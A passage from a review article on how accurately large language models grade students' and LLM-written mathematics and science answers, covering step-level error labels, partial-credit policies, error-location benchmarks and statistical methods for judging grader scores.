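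In politics, the labels made almost no difference to CCS, and QWK was slightly higher without them, so they were probably not worth a teacher's effort.

This comparison changes the form of the examples as well as their labels, because without step marks the system stores whole answers instead of single steps. Yan and colleagues also report QWK, CCS and errors on totals but not step exact match, which would have tested most directly whether step labels improve step marks. The results are therefore good evidence for step labels in mathematics, at least on this one run, but weak evidence for a general rule.

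### The same tests on Qwen3.8-27B

Yan and colleagues repeated the main comparison with Qwen3.8-27B, an open model they ran on their own hardware. With the benchmark's prompt, its average QWK was about 6 points above DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. More than two-thirds of that lead came from mathematics gap filling, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash did unusually badly.

| Qwen3.8-27B | QWK, benchmark's prompt | QWK, TeachGrade | CCS, benchmark's prompt | CCS, TeachGrade |
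|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, short answer | 63.60 | 66.07 | 45.09 | 60.83 |
| History, short answer | 91.54 | 92.03 | 83.29 | 91.07 |
| Mathematics, short answer | 82.69 | 86.91 | 67.29 | 82.59 |
| Politics, short answer | 91.56 | 92.94 | 75.67 | 84.08 |
| English, gap filling | 53.02 | 74.02 | 69.59 | 77.39 |
| Average of all twelve tasks | 81.34 | 85.42 | 73.74 | 82.56 |

TeachGrade raised CCS on all twelve tasks and QWK on all but chemistry, which has only 30 test answers. As with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the totals in history and politics were already so good that QWK had little room to improve, but CCS rose by about 8 points in both.

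Yan and colleagues give no step exact match for Qwen3.8-27B, so we don't know how many of its step marks were wrong. In physics, TeachGrade improved the model's QWK by 2.5 points and its CCS by almost 16, which suggests that the model had been making many step-marking mistakes that didn't show in its totals.

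## Graders that name the error and misjudge its cost

A grader can identify the right cause of an error at the right step and still deduct the wrong number of marks. On the rectangle question, it might label the second step "calculation error", as the teacher did, but give it 0 or 2 marks instead of 1. Its F1 would be perfect, even if the score counted pairs of steps and causes. The step marks Yan and colleagues collected can't distinguish this failure from a missed mistake, because the researchers didn't compare the model's explanations with the experts'. Studies that examine a grader's marks and reasons together can distinguish the two.

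### Real exam answers

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four LLMs mark 224 exam answers by high-school students, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as sequences and derivatives. Mao and colleagues used software to convert the handwritten answers into English text and discarded those with serious transcription errors. Experts also marked every answer. Each model saw the problem, the answer and a reference solution with marks, and had to reason in writing before giving a total.

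As a control, the researchers had LLMs write another 224 answers to the same problems, and experts marked those too.

| Grader | Average squared error, students | Average squared error, LLM-written | Exact mark, students (%) | Exact mark, LLM-written (%) | Off by 2 or more, students (%) | Off by 2 or more, LLM-written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 1.42 | 37.9 | 57.8 | 26.3 | 17.4 |
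| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.96 | 1.24 | 37.7 | 67.6 | 28.7 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 2.55 | 33.9 | 51.6 | 41.1 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 7.12 | 25.9 | 37.4 | 48.7 | 43.4 |

A second person re-marked 50 of the students' answers with the same marking scheme, a check that SAS-Bench lacks. This marker agreed exactly with the experts on 82% of them and was never off by two or more marks. The best models were off by at least two marks on more than a quarter of the students' answers.

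The squared error depends heavily on a few marks that are far off. Gemini 3 Pro was nine marks out on one answer, and that answer accounts for about 12% of its squared error on the students' work.

### Error carried forward

Many teachers penalise a mistake only once. They mark the later steps as if the wrong result were right, a practice known as error carried forward, or follow-through. A student who found a width of 4 cm for the rectangle and used it to get a perimeter of 22 cm would still get the marks for the last step.

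Gemini's nine-mark overestimate came from this kind of credit. The 14-mark question asks students to simplify a trigonometric function f(x), find f(0), the period and the intervals where the function increases, and then prove an inequality. The student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini identified this as a major error, but it gave full credit for f(0) and the period, carried the error forward through the rest of the answer, and awarded 11 marks, while the experts awarded 2.

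Gemini's extra marks for f(0) are easy to defend, because both expressions are 0 when x is 0 and the slip doesn't affect the answer. The extra marks for the inequality are harder to defend, because the student proved it for the wrong function. Gemini identified that this function has the same minimum as the right one over the interval, and still gave credit. The experts gave no marks for that part.

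In another case, the student checked only the first few terms of a sequence before declaring it geometric, and later left a term out of a sum. Gemini named both mistakes, taking off 1 mark for the missing proof and 3 for the faulty sum. Its final score was 10 out of 14, while the experts gave 5.

Mao and colleagues published two more cases, in which Gemini gave credit for work the student hadn't written down. All four cases are extreme, as they are among only about five student answers on which Gemini was off by five marks or more.

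The researchers also sorted all 64 answers on which Gemini was off by at least two marks. In 26, the disagreement was about how heavily to penalise a calculation or copying mistake. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic, and 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation. The researchers don't report how often Gemini had named the student's mistake, so we can't tell what share of these failures came from marking alone. Some of the 20 logical gaps must be mistakes that Gemini overlooked. The categories also provide little information about harsh marking, because the researchers describe all three as cases where Gemini was more lenient than the expert.

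### Why LLM-written answers were easier to mark

All four models marked the LLM-written answers more accurately than the students' answers, although DeepSeek-V3.2's squared error barely changed. Mao and colleagues suggest that LLMs' mistakes are more predictable. They used a small model to estimate how predictable each step in a faulty passage was from the steps before it, and their measure averaged 0.33 for LLM-written passages and 0.11 for students'.

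Untidy presentation doesn't seem to be the main reason for the marking errors. The researchers had an LLM rewrite 72 badly marked student answers in textbook style without changing the mathematics, and Gemini was still off by two or more marks on 64 of them.

The two sets also differ in other ways. The prompt for the LLM-written answers asked for all the necessary calculations, so those answers probably skip fewer steps. They also never went through handwriting recognition, which may have left some errors in the students' answers despite the checks. The gap is good evidence that results on LLM-written answers can overstate how well a model grades, but weaker evidence of why. SAS-Bench contains only LLM-written answers, so the same models might well do worse on real gaokao papers.

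### Double penalties in mathematical proofs

Graders can also deduct too many marks for a mistake. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, studied 435 proofs that three LLMs wrote for 145 competition problems. A team of three experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. The best grader, ProofGrader, gives OpenAI's o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, runs it five times and takes the median mark. Its marks differed from the experts' by 0.93 on average.

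ProofGrader gave more than one mark too many to 10.8% of the proofs and more than one mark too few to 12.2%. Ma and colleagues read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs had missed the experts' mark by two or more, and found several ways in which it misjudged a flaw:

- **It penalised one flaw twice.** A proof for a 2022 Putnam problem handled several cases correctly but ended with a wrong expression. An error like this can cost the marks for several stages of the proof and then trigger a separate deduction for a major error, which can bring a partly correct proof down to 0.
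- **It let a small slip void valid work.** A geometry proof used a sound method but mislabelled a point. ProofGrader treated all the later statements about angles and lines as unproven.
- **It treated a fatal flaw as a minor one.** One proof relied on a quantity never being negative, which is false. When a proof rests on a false claim like this, ProofGrader often sees only a missing justification and gives partial credit.

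The paper doesn't count how often each problem occurred. It also covers only LLM-written proofs, and some of the failures may be rare in students' work. For example, LLMs often begin a proof with a failed attempt and then restart correctly, and ProofGrader penalised such proofs.

Ma and colleagues also varied what o3 saw. The table gives results for single runs.

| Given with the problem and the proof | Average error (marks) | Average bias (marks) | Within one mark of the experts (%) |
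|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | +0.92 | 49.5 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65.3 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5 |

The marking scheme helped o3 more than the reference solution did. Unlike a reference solution, a marking scheme shows how many points each part of a proof is worth, so much of o3's error probably came from not knowing how many points to deduct for a mistake.

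In over 60% of the compared cases, o3 gave a higher mark with neither document than with both. Without them, it overmarked proofs that deserved 0 to 2 by an average of 1.7 marks. But for proofs that deserved 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 marks more with both documents than with neither.

Some of this overmarking happens because the grader misses the error, rather than because it misjudges how many marks to deduct. On another Putnam proof, o3 found a critical flaw when it had both documents and gave 1 mark. Without them, it called the proof essentially correct and gave 7.

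### Whether newer models do better

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested 20 models on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They started with correct solutions, left some intact and inserted errors into the others by hand, with each error meant to lose a particular number of marks. The solutions are therefore neither students' answers nor ordinary LLM-written proofs. Two experts who marked them independently agreed with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them.

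The next table compares older and newer models from three companies, each given both documents. Where the researchers tested a model in two settings, the table shows the setting with the higher QWK.

| Company | Older model | QWK | Bias (marks) | Newer model | QWK | Bias (marks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.1 | GPT-5 | 0.56 | +1.0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | +1.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | +1.4 |
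| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.61 | +0.3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | −0.6 |

GPT-5 was far better than GPT-4o, but the newer Google and DeepSeek models did no better than their predecessors. With only 48 solutions, differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful. The newest models in the study date from April 2026, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

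The direction of the bias also depends on the material. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, every model that Ma and colleagues tested gave LLM-written proofs too many marks. Under the same conditions in the olympiad study, the Claude and DeepSeek models gave too few marks to solutions that were mostly right but had one inserted error. Graders that are unsure how many marks to deduct for a mistake may give scores closer to the middle of the scale, which would be too high for the many LLM-written proofs that were mostly wrong and too low for the olympiad solutions.

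Ospanov and colleagues improved some models' grading without retraining them. In their method, a model writes a justification for every possible mark from 0 to 7. Over 16 rounds, it then rates how fair the justifications are, with more rounds for the promising marks. Compared with ProofGrader's prompt and a majority vote over 16 runs, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's QWK from 0.46 to 0.63 and cut its bias from 1.3 marks to 0.3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not improve. The Gemini result suggests that the model had often already detected enough to choose a better mark, although arguing for low marks may also have led it to find more errors.

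### Repeating the marking

If a grader made random errors in how many marks to deduct for a mistake, averaging several runs would fix much of the problem. Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, tested this on 900 conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematics to an AI assistant. Three human raters judged each conversation against two or three yes-or-no criteria, which gave 2,100 decisions.

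Four models judged the same criteria up to seven times each. Each model's judgments were highly consistent across runs (kappa of 0.89 to 0.97) but agreed less with the human majority (0.70 to 0.77). Using a majority vote of seven runs instead of a single run raised agreement with people by at most 0.02, which was not statistically significant.

The most repeatable model wasn't the most accurate. Gemini 3 Flash's marks varied least between runs, but their kappa with the human raters was about 0.72, compared with about 0.76 for GPT-5.4 Nano, whose marks varied most. A school might turn off the randomness in a model's output to make marks repeatable, but doing so cut Nano's single-run agreement with the raters from 0.75 to 0.56.

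The criteria in Frohn's study had no partial credit, so its results can't show whether a model takes off too many marks or too few. Voting didn't help much with partial credit either. On the students' exam answers in *RealMath-Eval*, the grader gave the exact mark slightly more often with voting (38.8% of answers, against 37.7% without), but it was also off by two or more marks more often (31.2%, against 28.7%).

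More reasoning before each decision helped some models. For Gemini 3 Flash, it raised agreement with the raters from 0.71 to 0.78.

### Explanations that resemble a teacher's

*Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) gives little support for trusting a mark more when its explanation sounds like one a colleague would write. The researchers had seven LLMs, all now old, mark 30 emails that American college students wrote in Chinese, from 0 to 6. They measured how close each model's explanation was in meaning to one human rater's, with identical texts scoring 1.

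GPT-4o's marks agreed with that rater's about as well as a second human's did (QWK of 0.86 against 0.87). But when GPT-4o gave exactly the same mark as the rater, its explanations had an average similarity of only 0.45 to the rater's. OpenAI's o1 agreed less on marks (0.66), but its explanations were more similar (0.60).

For six of the seven models in Hua and colleagues' tables, explanations were more similar on average when the marks differed by one than when they matched, although for Gemini 2.0 this rests on a single email. This contradicts their conclusion that explanations are more alike when the marks match. The similarity measure is also crude, because two explanations that discuss the same topics can score well even if one of them is wrong.

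### A different marking policy

The models may be applying a different scoring policy rather than misjudging how many marks an error should lose. This is most plausible for the students' exam answers. Error carried forward is a respectable practice, and in the two cases where Gemini named the key error, Mao and colleagues describe the problem as one of scoring policy more than of detection. Their prompt asked for partial credit and told the models to focus on "mathematical understanding rather than formatting", but it didn't say when credit should stop after a mistake.

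But the prompt did explain that the marks in the reference solution were cumulative, so a mark of 3 meant all the steps up to that point were correct. Read literally, this rule makes nine extra marks after an early error hard to justify. The second human marker applied the same scheme almost exactly as the experts did, though that person may have known local conventions that the models didn't.

Two marked examples from the same problem, one strong and one weak, barely helped the models apply the marking policy. Gemini's share of exact marks on students' answers rose from 37.7% to 38.3%, and Qwen 3.5 Plus's rose from 37.9% to 39.3%. However, a very good and a very bad answer may be little guide to marking the answers in between, where the policy matters most.

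The studies of proofs show roughly how much grading policy can explain. When Ma and colleagues replaced the experts' marking schemes with LLM-written ones for the same problems, o3's average error rose from 0.96 marks to between 1.16 and 1.20. Changing the scheme therefore matters, but most of the error was already present with the experts' schemes. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to follow the scheme strictly cut its bias by about half, from 0.63 to 0.32 marks, but reduced its average error only from 1.34 to 1.23.

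Uniform leniency doesn't fully explain the olympiad results either. Gemini 3 Pro's marks had a root-mean-square error of 2.45 and were 1.4 too high on average. Subtracting 1.4 from every mark would reduce the error only to about 2.0, compared with 1.1 between the two experts. This calculation doesn't rule out a policy like error carried forward, which would raise some marks more than others.

The double penalties on LLM-written proofs are harder to defend as a policy. The instructions for writing the marking schemes allowed only the largest deduction, which suggests penalties were not meant to accumulate. But they didn't specify whether a flaw that had already lost the proof the marks for a stage should also lead to a deduction, so ProofGrader may have been following an incomplete rule.

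A direct test would be to state in the prompt exactly when credit continues after a mistake and when it stops, and then mark the same students' answers again. Mao and colleagues tried a prompt called "Follow-Through First", but it didn't test this, because it told the model to continue a student's unfinished reasoning before marking. It made the marks slightly worse. Until someone runs the direct test, policy remains a plausible explanation for part of the leniency towards students. Even if that explanation is right, the student with the wrong trigonometric function would still get 11 marks instead of 2 in an exam that uses the stricter rule.

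## Measures that keep the location of an error

Merged F1 loses the location of an error because of what it counts. The same formula keeps the location if the unit is a step paired with a cause:

F1 = 2 × matching pairs / (grader's pairs + teacher's pairs)

This change can reverse the ranking of two graders. On the ellipse answer, which has nine such pairs, the grader that missed only the formula error has a merged F1 of 0.8 and a pair F1 of 0.94. The grader that put all three causes on the last step has a merged F1 of 1 and a pair F1 of 0.

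Lai and colleagues pooled their labels because they had too few. Pair F1 has the same problem, but it can be computed by matching labels step by step and then adding up the matches over a whole task. Even chemistry, the smallest task, has about 250 steps in its 50 answers. Scores for rare causes would still be noisy.

### Finding the first wrong step

A simpler measure ignores causes and asks only where a solution first goes wrong. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 LLM-written solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. A model must give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. The benchmark's F1 is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

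F1 = 2 × A_flawed × A_correct / (A_flawed + A_correct)

A_flawed is the share of flawed solutions for which the model names exactly the right step, and A_correct is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so a model that gets 60% of the flawed solutions and 90% of the correct ones right scores 0.72. A model that accepts every solution or always names the first step as wrong scores 0. Guessing can still score above 0. If a quarter of the errors are in the same step, a grader that picks between "correct" and that step at random, with equal probability, scores 0.20.

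In December 2024, GPT-4o averaged 61.9 out of 100 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged 87.9. GPT-4o's score fell from 79.2 on grade-school problems to 53.5 on Omni-MATH, one of the two olympiad-level sets, while o1-mini's fell less, from 93.2 to 82.4. Both models are now old, but researchers still use the benchmark and its F1, for example in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

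Later benchmarks test for more than the first error. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) describes PRMBench, which has 83,456 step labels on 6,216 problems and combines the F1 scores for right and wrong steps. *MPBench* (2025), whose problems include images, tests finding the first error separately from finding all errors. Finding all errors is closer to what a teacher does with an exam answer.

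Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, report that GPT-5 accepted 97.1% of the correct grade-school solutions in ProcessBench but found the first error in only 4.8% of the flawed ones. Picking a step at random would find about 19%. The most likely explanation is a mismatch in numbering. ProcessBench counts steps from 0, and in one published case GPT-4 described the annotators' error exactly but placed it in step 3 instead of step 2, as a model that counts from 1 would. If this happened throughout, the study marked correct locations as wrong. It is less likely that GPT-5 missed most of the errors, because GPT-4o scored 79.2 on the same problems in 2024.

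### Detecting and locating errors in students' work

Some tests use simulated student solutions instead of real ones. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested LLMs on 1,002 flawed attempts at grade-school problems, taken from tutoring dialogues in which an LLM played the student. GPT-4o found the first wrong step in 54% of them, and in 64% when it also saw a reference solution. Choosing a step at random was right 18% of the time. Every attempt contained an error, so the test doesn't measure how often a model reports errors in correct solutions.

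Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *VEHME*, tested models on 9,062 handwritten answers from Korean schools. Each model received the question, a reference answer and an image of the student's work, and had to identify whether the work was wrong and, if so, where. VEHME is also the name of the small model they trained for this task.

| Model | Detecting an error, accuracy (%) | Locating it, accuracy (%) |
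|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.40 | 67.40 |
| VEHME | 73.01 | 61.13 |
| GPT-4o | 73.00 | 62.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.01 | 63.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.15 | 38.98 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 19.49 | 44.78 |

The top four models score 8 to 12 points lower when they have to locate the error than when they only have to detect it. The drop on flawed answers is probably about twice that, because the location score also includes error-free answers, which make up roughly half the data. A model gets those right by naming no location, so a grader that never named one would score about 50%, well above GPT-4o mini. This scoring rule probably also explains how Llama 3.2 could score higher at locating errors than at detecting them.

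Nguyen and colleagues also used another LLM, QwQ-32B, to judge whether each location was right. That model had supplied VEHME's training examples, so its judgments may have been biased towards VEHME.

On real handwriting, a model can also miss an error because it reads the line it expects instead of the one on the page. In *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath*, Lucy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models from 2025 about 2,030 images of students' work. The models did worst on questions about correctness and errors. They were also worse at describing flawed work than correct work, and this gap remained when the researchers retested four of the models on a sample of the images that the lead author had redrawn neatly. Of those four models' wrong descriptions of flawed work, 29% to 35% matched what students with correct answers had done.

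*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison between detecting an error and locating it. The study gave eight models 237 physics solutions written by LLMs, 107 of which contained an error. Without a reference answer, the models flagged 62% of the flawed solutions on average but named the first wrong step in only 26%. With the correct answer, they flagged 84% and named the first wrong step in 38%, but they also blamed a step after the true error more often, in 35% of flawed solutions, up from 21%.

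This matters for exam marking because graders usually have the reference answer. A grader can tell from a wrong final line that the solution contains an error, but may then place the error too near the end.

### Baselines for a location score

In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) show why a high location score can mean little on its own. They planted one error in each of a set of typed solutions to engineering problems and asked thirteen recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, to find it. The models averaged 97.4% on one kind of error and 95.7% on another. But the first kind was always in step 1, and the second was in step 2 in 49 of 52 solutions. A grader that always named step 1 for the first kind and step 2 for the second would have scored 100% and 94.2%. The researchers describe the location scores as partly guessable.

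A similar grader for exam answers would assign the most common cause of error to every step. Suppose that cause occurs on 20 of every 100 steps and the teacher records 30 step-and-cause pairs. Then 20 of the grader's 100 pairs match the teacher's, for an F1 of 0.31. This is lower than the score a constant guess earned under merged F1, but still above zero. A model that beats the best constant guess must be using information in the answers, not only knowledge of which mistakes are common.

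The model could still identify which mistakes a student made without locating them correctly. To test this, a researcher can shuffle the model's labels among the steps of each answer, recalculate pair F1, and repeat many times. Shuffling doesn't change merged F1, or the Errors Consistency Score if the totals stay the same, so if pair F1 is higher for the real labels than for the shuffled ones, the difference comes from location. If the teacher puts a cause on t of an answer's n steps and the model puts it on g of them, shuffling produces t × g / n matches on average.

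For the ellipse answer, a grader with all nine pairs right would still average an F1 of 0.56 after shuffling, mostly because "Calculation error" is on five of the seven steps. Shuffling doesn't change a one-step answer, so this comparison should exclude mathematics gap filling. A variant keeps the steps the model marked as faulty and shuffles only the causes among them. This tests whether the model matches causes to the right steps, which Grader A failed to do.

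An independent second marker is needed to show how high a good score could be, since guessing and shuffling don't show this. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators labelled 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step. The models' 38% looks much better next to that 43%, although the pilot was small and used different solutions.

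Human experts also agree less often when a solution contains an error. For ProcessBench, the first three experts all agreed on 96% of the correct grade-school solutions but 67% of the flawed ones. On Omni-MATH, they agreed on 80% and 48%. Zheng and colleagues added up to two more experts when the first three disagreed, and discarded about 30% of solutions because no three experts agreed. The benchmark therefore contains the clearer cases, and a model that does well on it may do worse on ordinary student work.

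### Resampling questions

A score also needs a margin of error. The bootstrap estimates one by drawing thousands of random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score for each. SAS-Bench has about four answers per question, and these are not independent, because a grader that misunderstands the question or the reference answer may misjudge all four. Sampling answers individually treats this one failure as four independent errors, which makes the margin too narrow.

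A standard formula multiplies the variance of an average by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of answers per question and r is the correlation between the grader's results on them. If m is 4 and r is 0.5, the variance is 2.5 times as large, so 100 answers carry as much information as 40 independent ones and the margin of error should be about 1.6 times as wide.

The remedy is to resample whole questions, keeping each question's answers together. Yan and colleagues do this for their step-mark results, with 3,000 resamples, and Yeadon and colleagues do it for their 79 questions, each with three solutions. This isn't enough for a task as small as chemistry, because nine questions are too few to show how much a grader's performance would vary on other questions.

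A researcher who compares scores for the real and shuffled labels should calculate both from the same resampled questions, so that a hard question affects both scores alike.

### Disagreement about steps and causes

Pair F1 counts every mismatch as a full error, even when the grader's label is defensible. Such mismatches can arise when the boundaries between steps are unclear. If a student writes a formula and substitutes numbers on the same line, one annotator may see one step and another may see two.

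Zheng and colleagues found that LLM-written solutions also varied a lot in how they were divided into steps, so they had a model divide them again before the experts labelled them. A benchmark can then show every marker and model the same numbered steps. Photographed homework doesn't come with these numbers. *HG-Bench* (2026) tested nine models on 500 samples of handwritten schoolwork and found that the models' main weakness was marking out the individual steps on the page.

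Giving credit for a neighbouring step seems a fair compromise, and in the pilot by Yeadon and colleagues it raised human agreement from 43% to 64%. It also makes guessing easier. In a three-step answer, a random guess names the exact step a third of the time but lands within one step 78% of the time. For this reason, Yeadon and colleagues corrected for chance:

Skill = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

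When the models had no reference answer, giving credit for choosing a step next to the error raised their average score by 11 points, but it raised the chance score by 14. Skill stayed at 0.20, so the models weren't just narrowly missing the right step. Such credit would be almost meaningless in history, where answers average 1.8 steps.

Another option is to report the distance between the two locations. *Cliff* (2026) compares the sentences where a human and an LLM first mark an error, and concludes that highly capable models locate first errors reliably. Srivatsa and colleagues divide the distance by the number of steps and keep its direction. Their models tended to place misunderstandings of the question much too late, a pattern that exact accuracy would not show.

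Causes overlap too, so a grader can miss a match by choosing a different but equally defensible label. Annotators could list every acceptable cause for a step and count a match on any of them, but this takes more work, and long lists would make guessing easy again. A simpler remedy is to report F1 for faulty steps alongside pair F1. A large gap between the two would mean that the grader finds the right steps but disagrees with the annotators about why they are wrong. Comparing that gap with a second marker's would show how much of it is ordinary disagreement.

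The hardest cases are steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake. ProcessBench excludes them by stopping at the first error, because whether the later steps are correct is debatable. This omits many steps that matter in exam marking. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 LLM-written mathematics solutions judged step by step, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with a wrong final answer were correct. A student may have earned marks for such steps, and a first-error score can't show whether the grader awarded those marks.

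The alternative is to label only the steps that introduce a mistake. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) used this rule in its prompt for Claude Opus 5.5, instructing the model not to count valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result as an error. The human annotators have to follow the same rule, or the grader will score lower for following it. If four of the five calculation errors in the ellipse answer were inherited, a grader that labelled only the original one would have an F1 of 0.33 for calculation errors.
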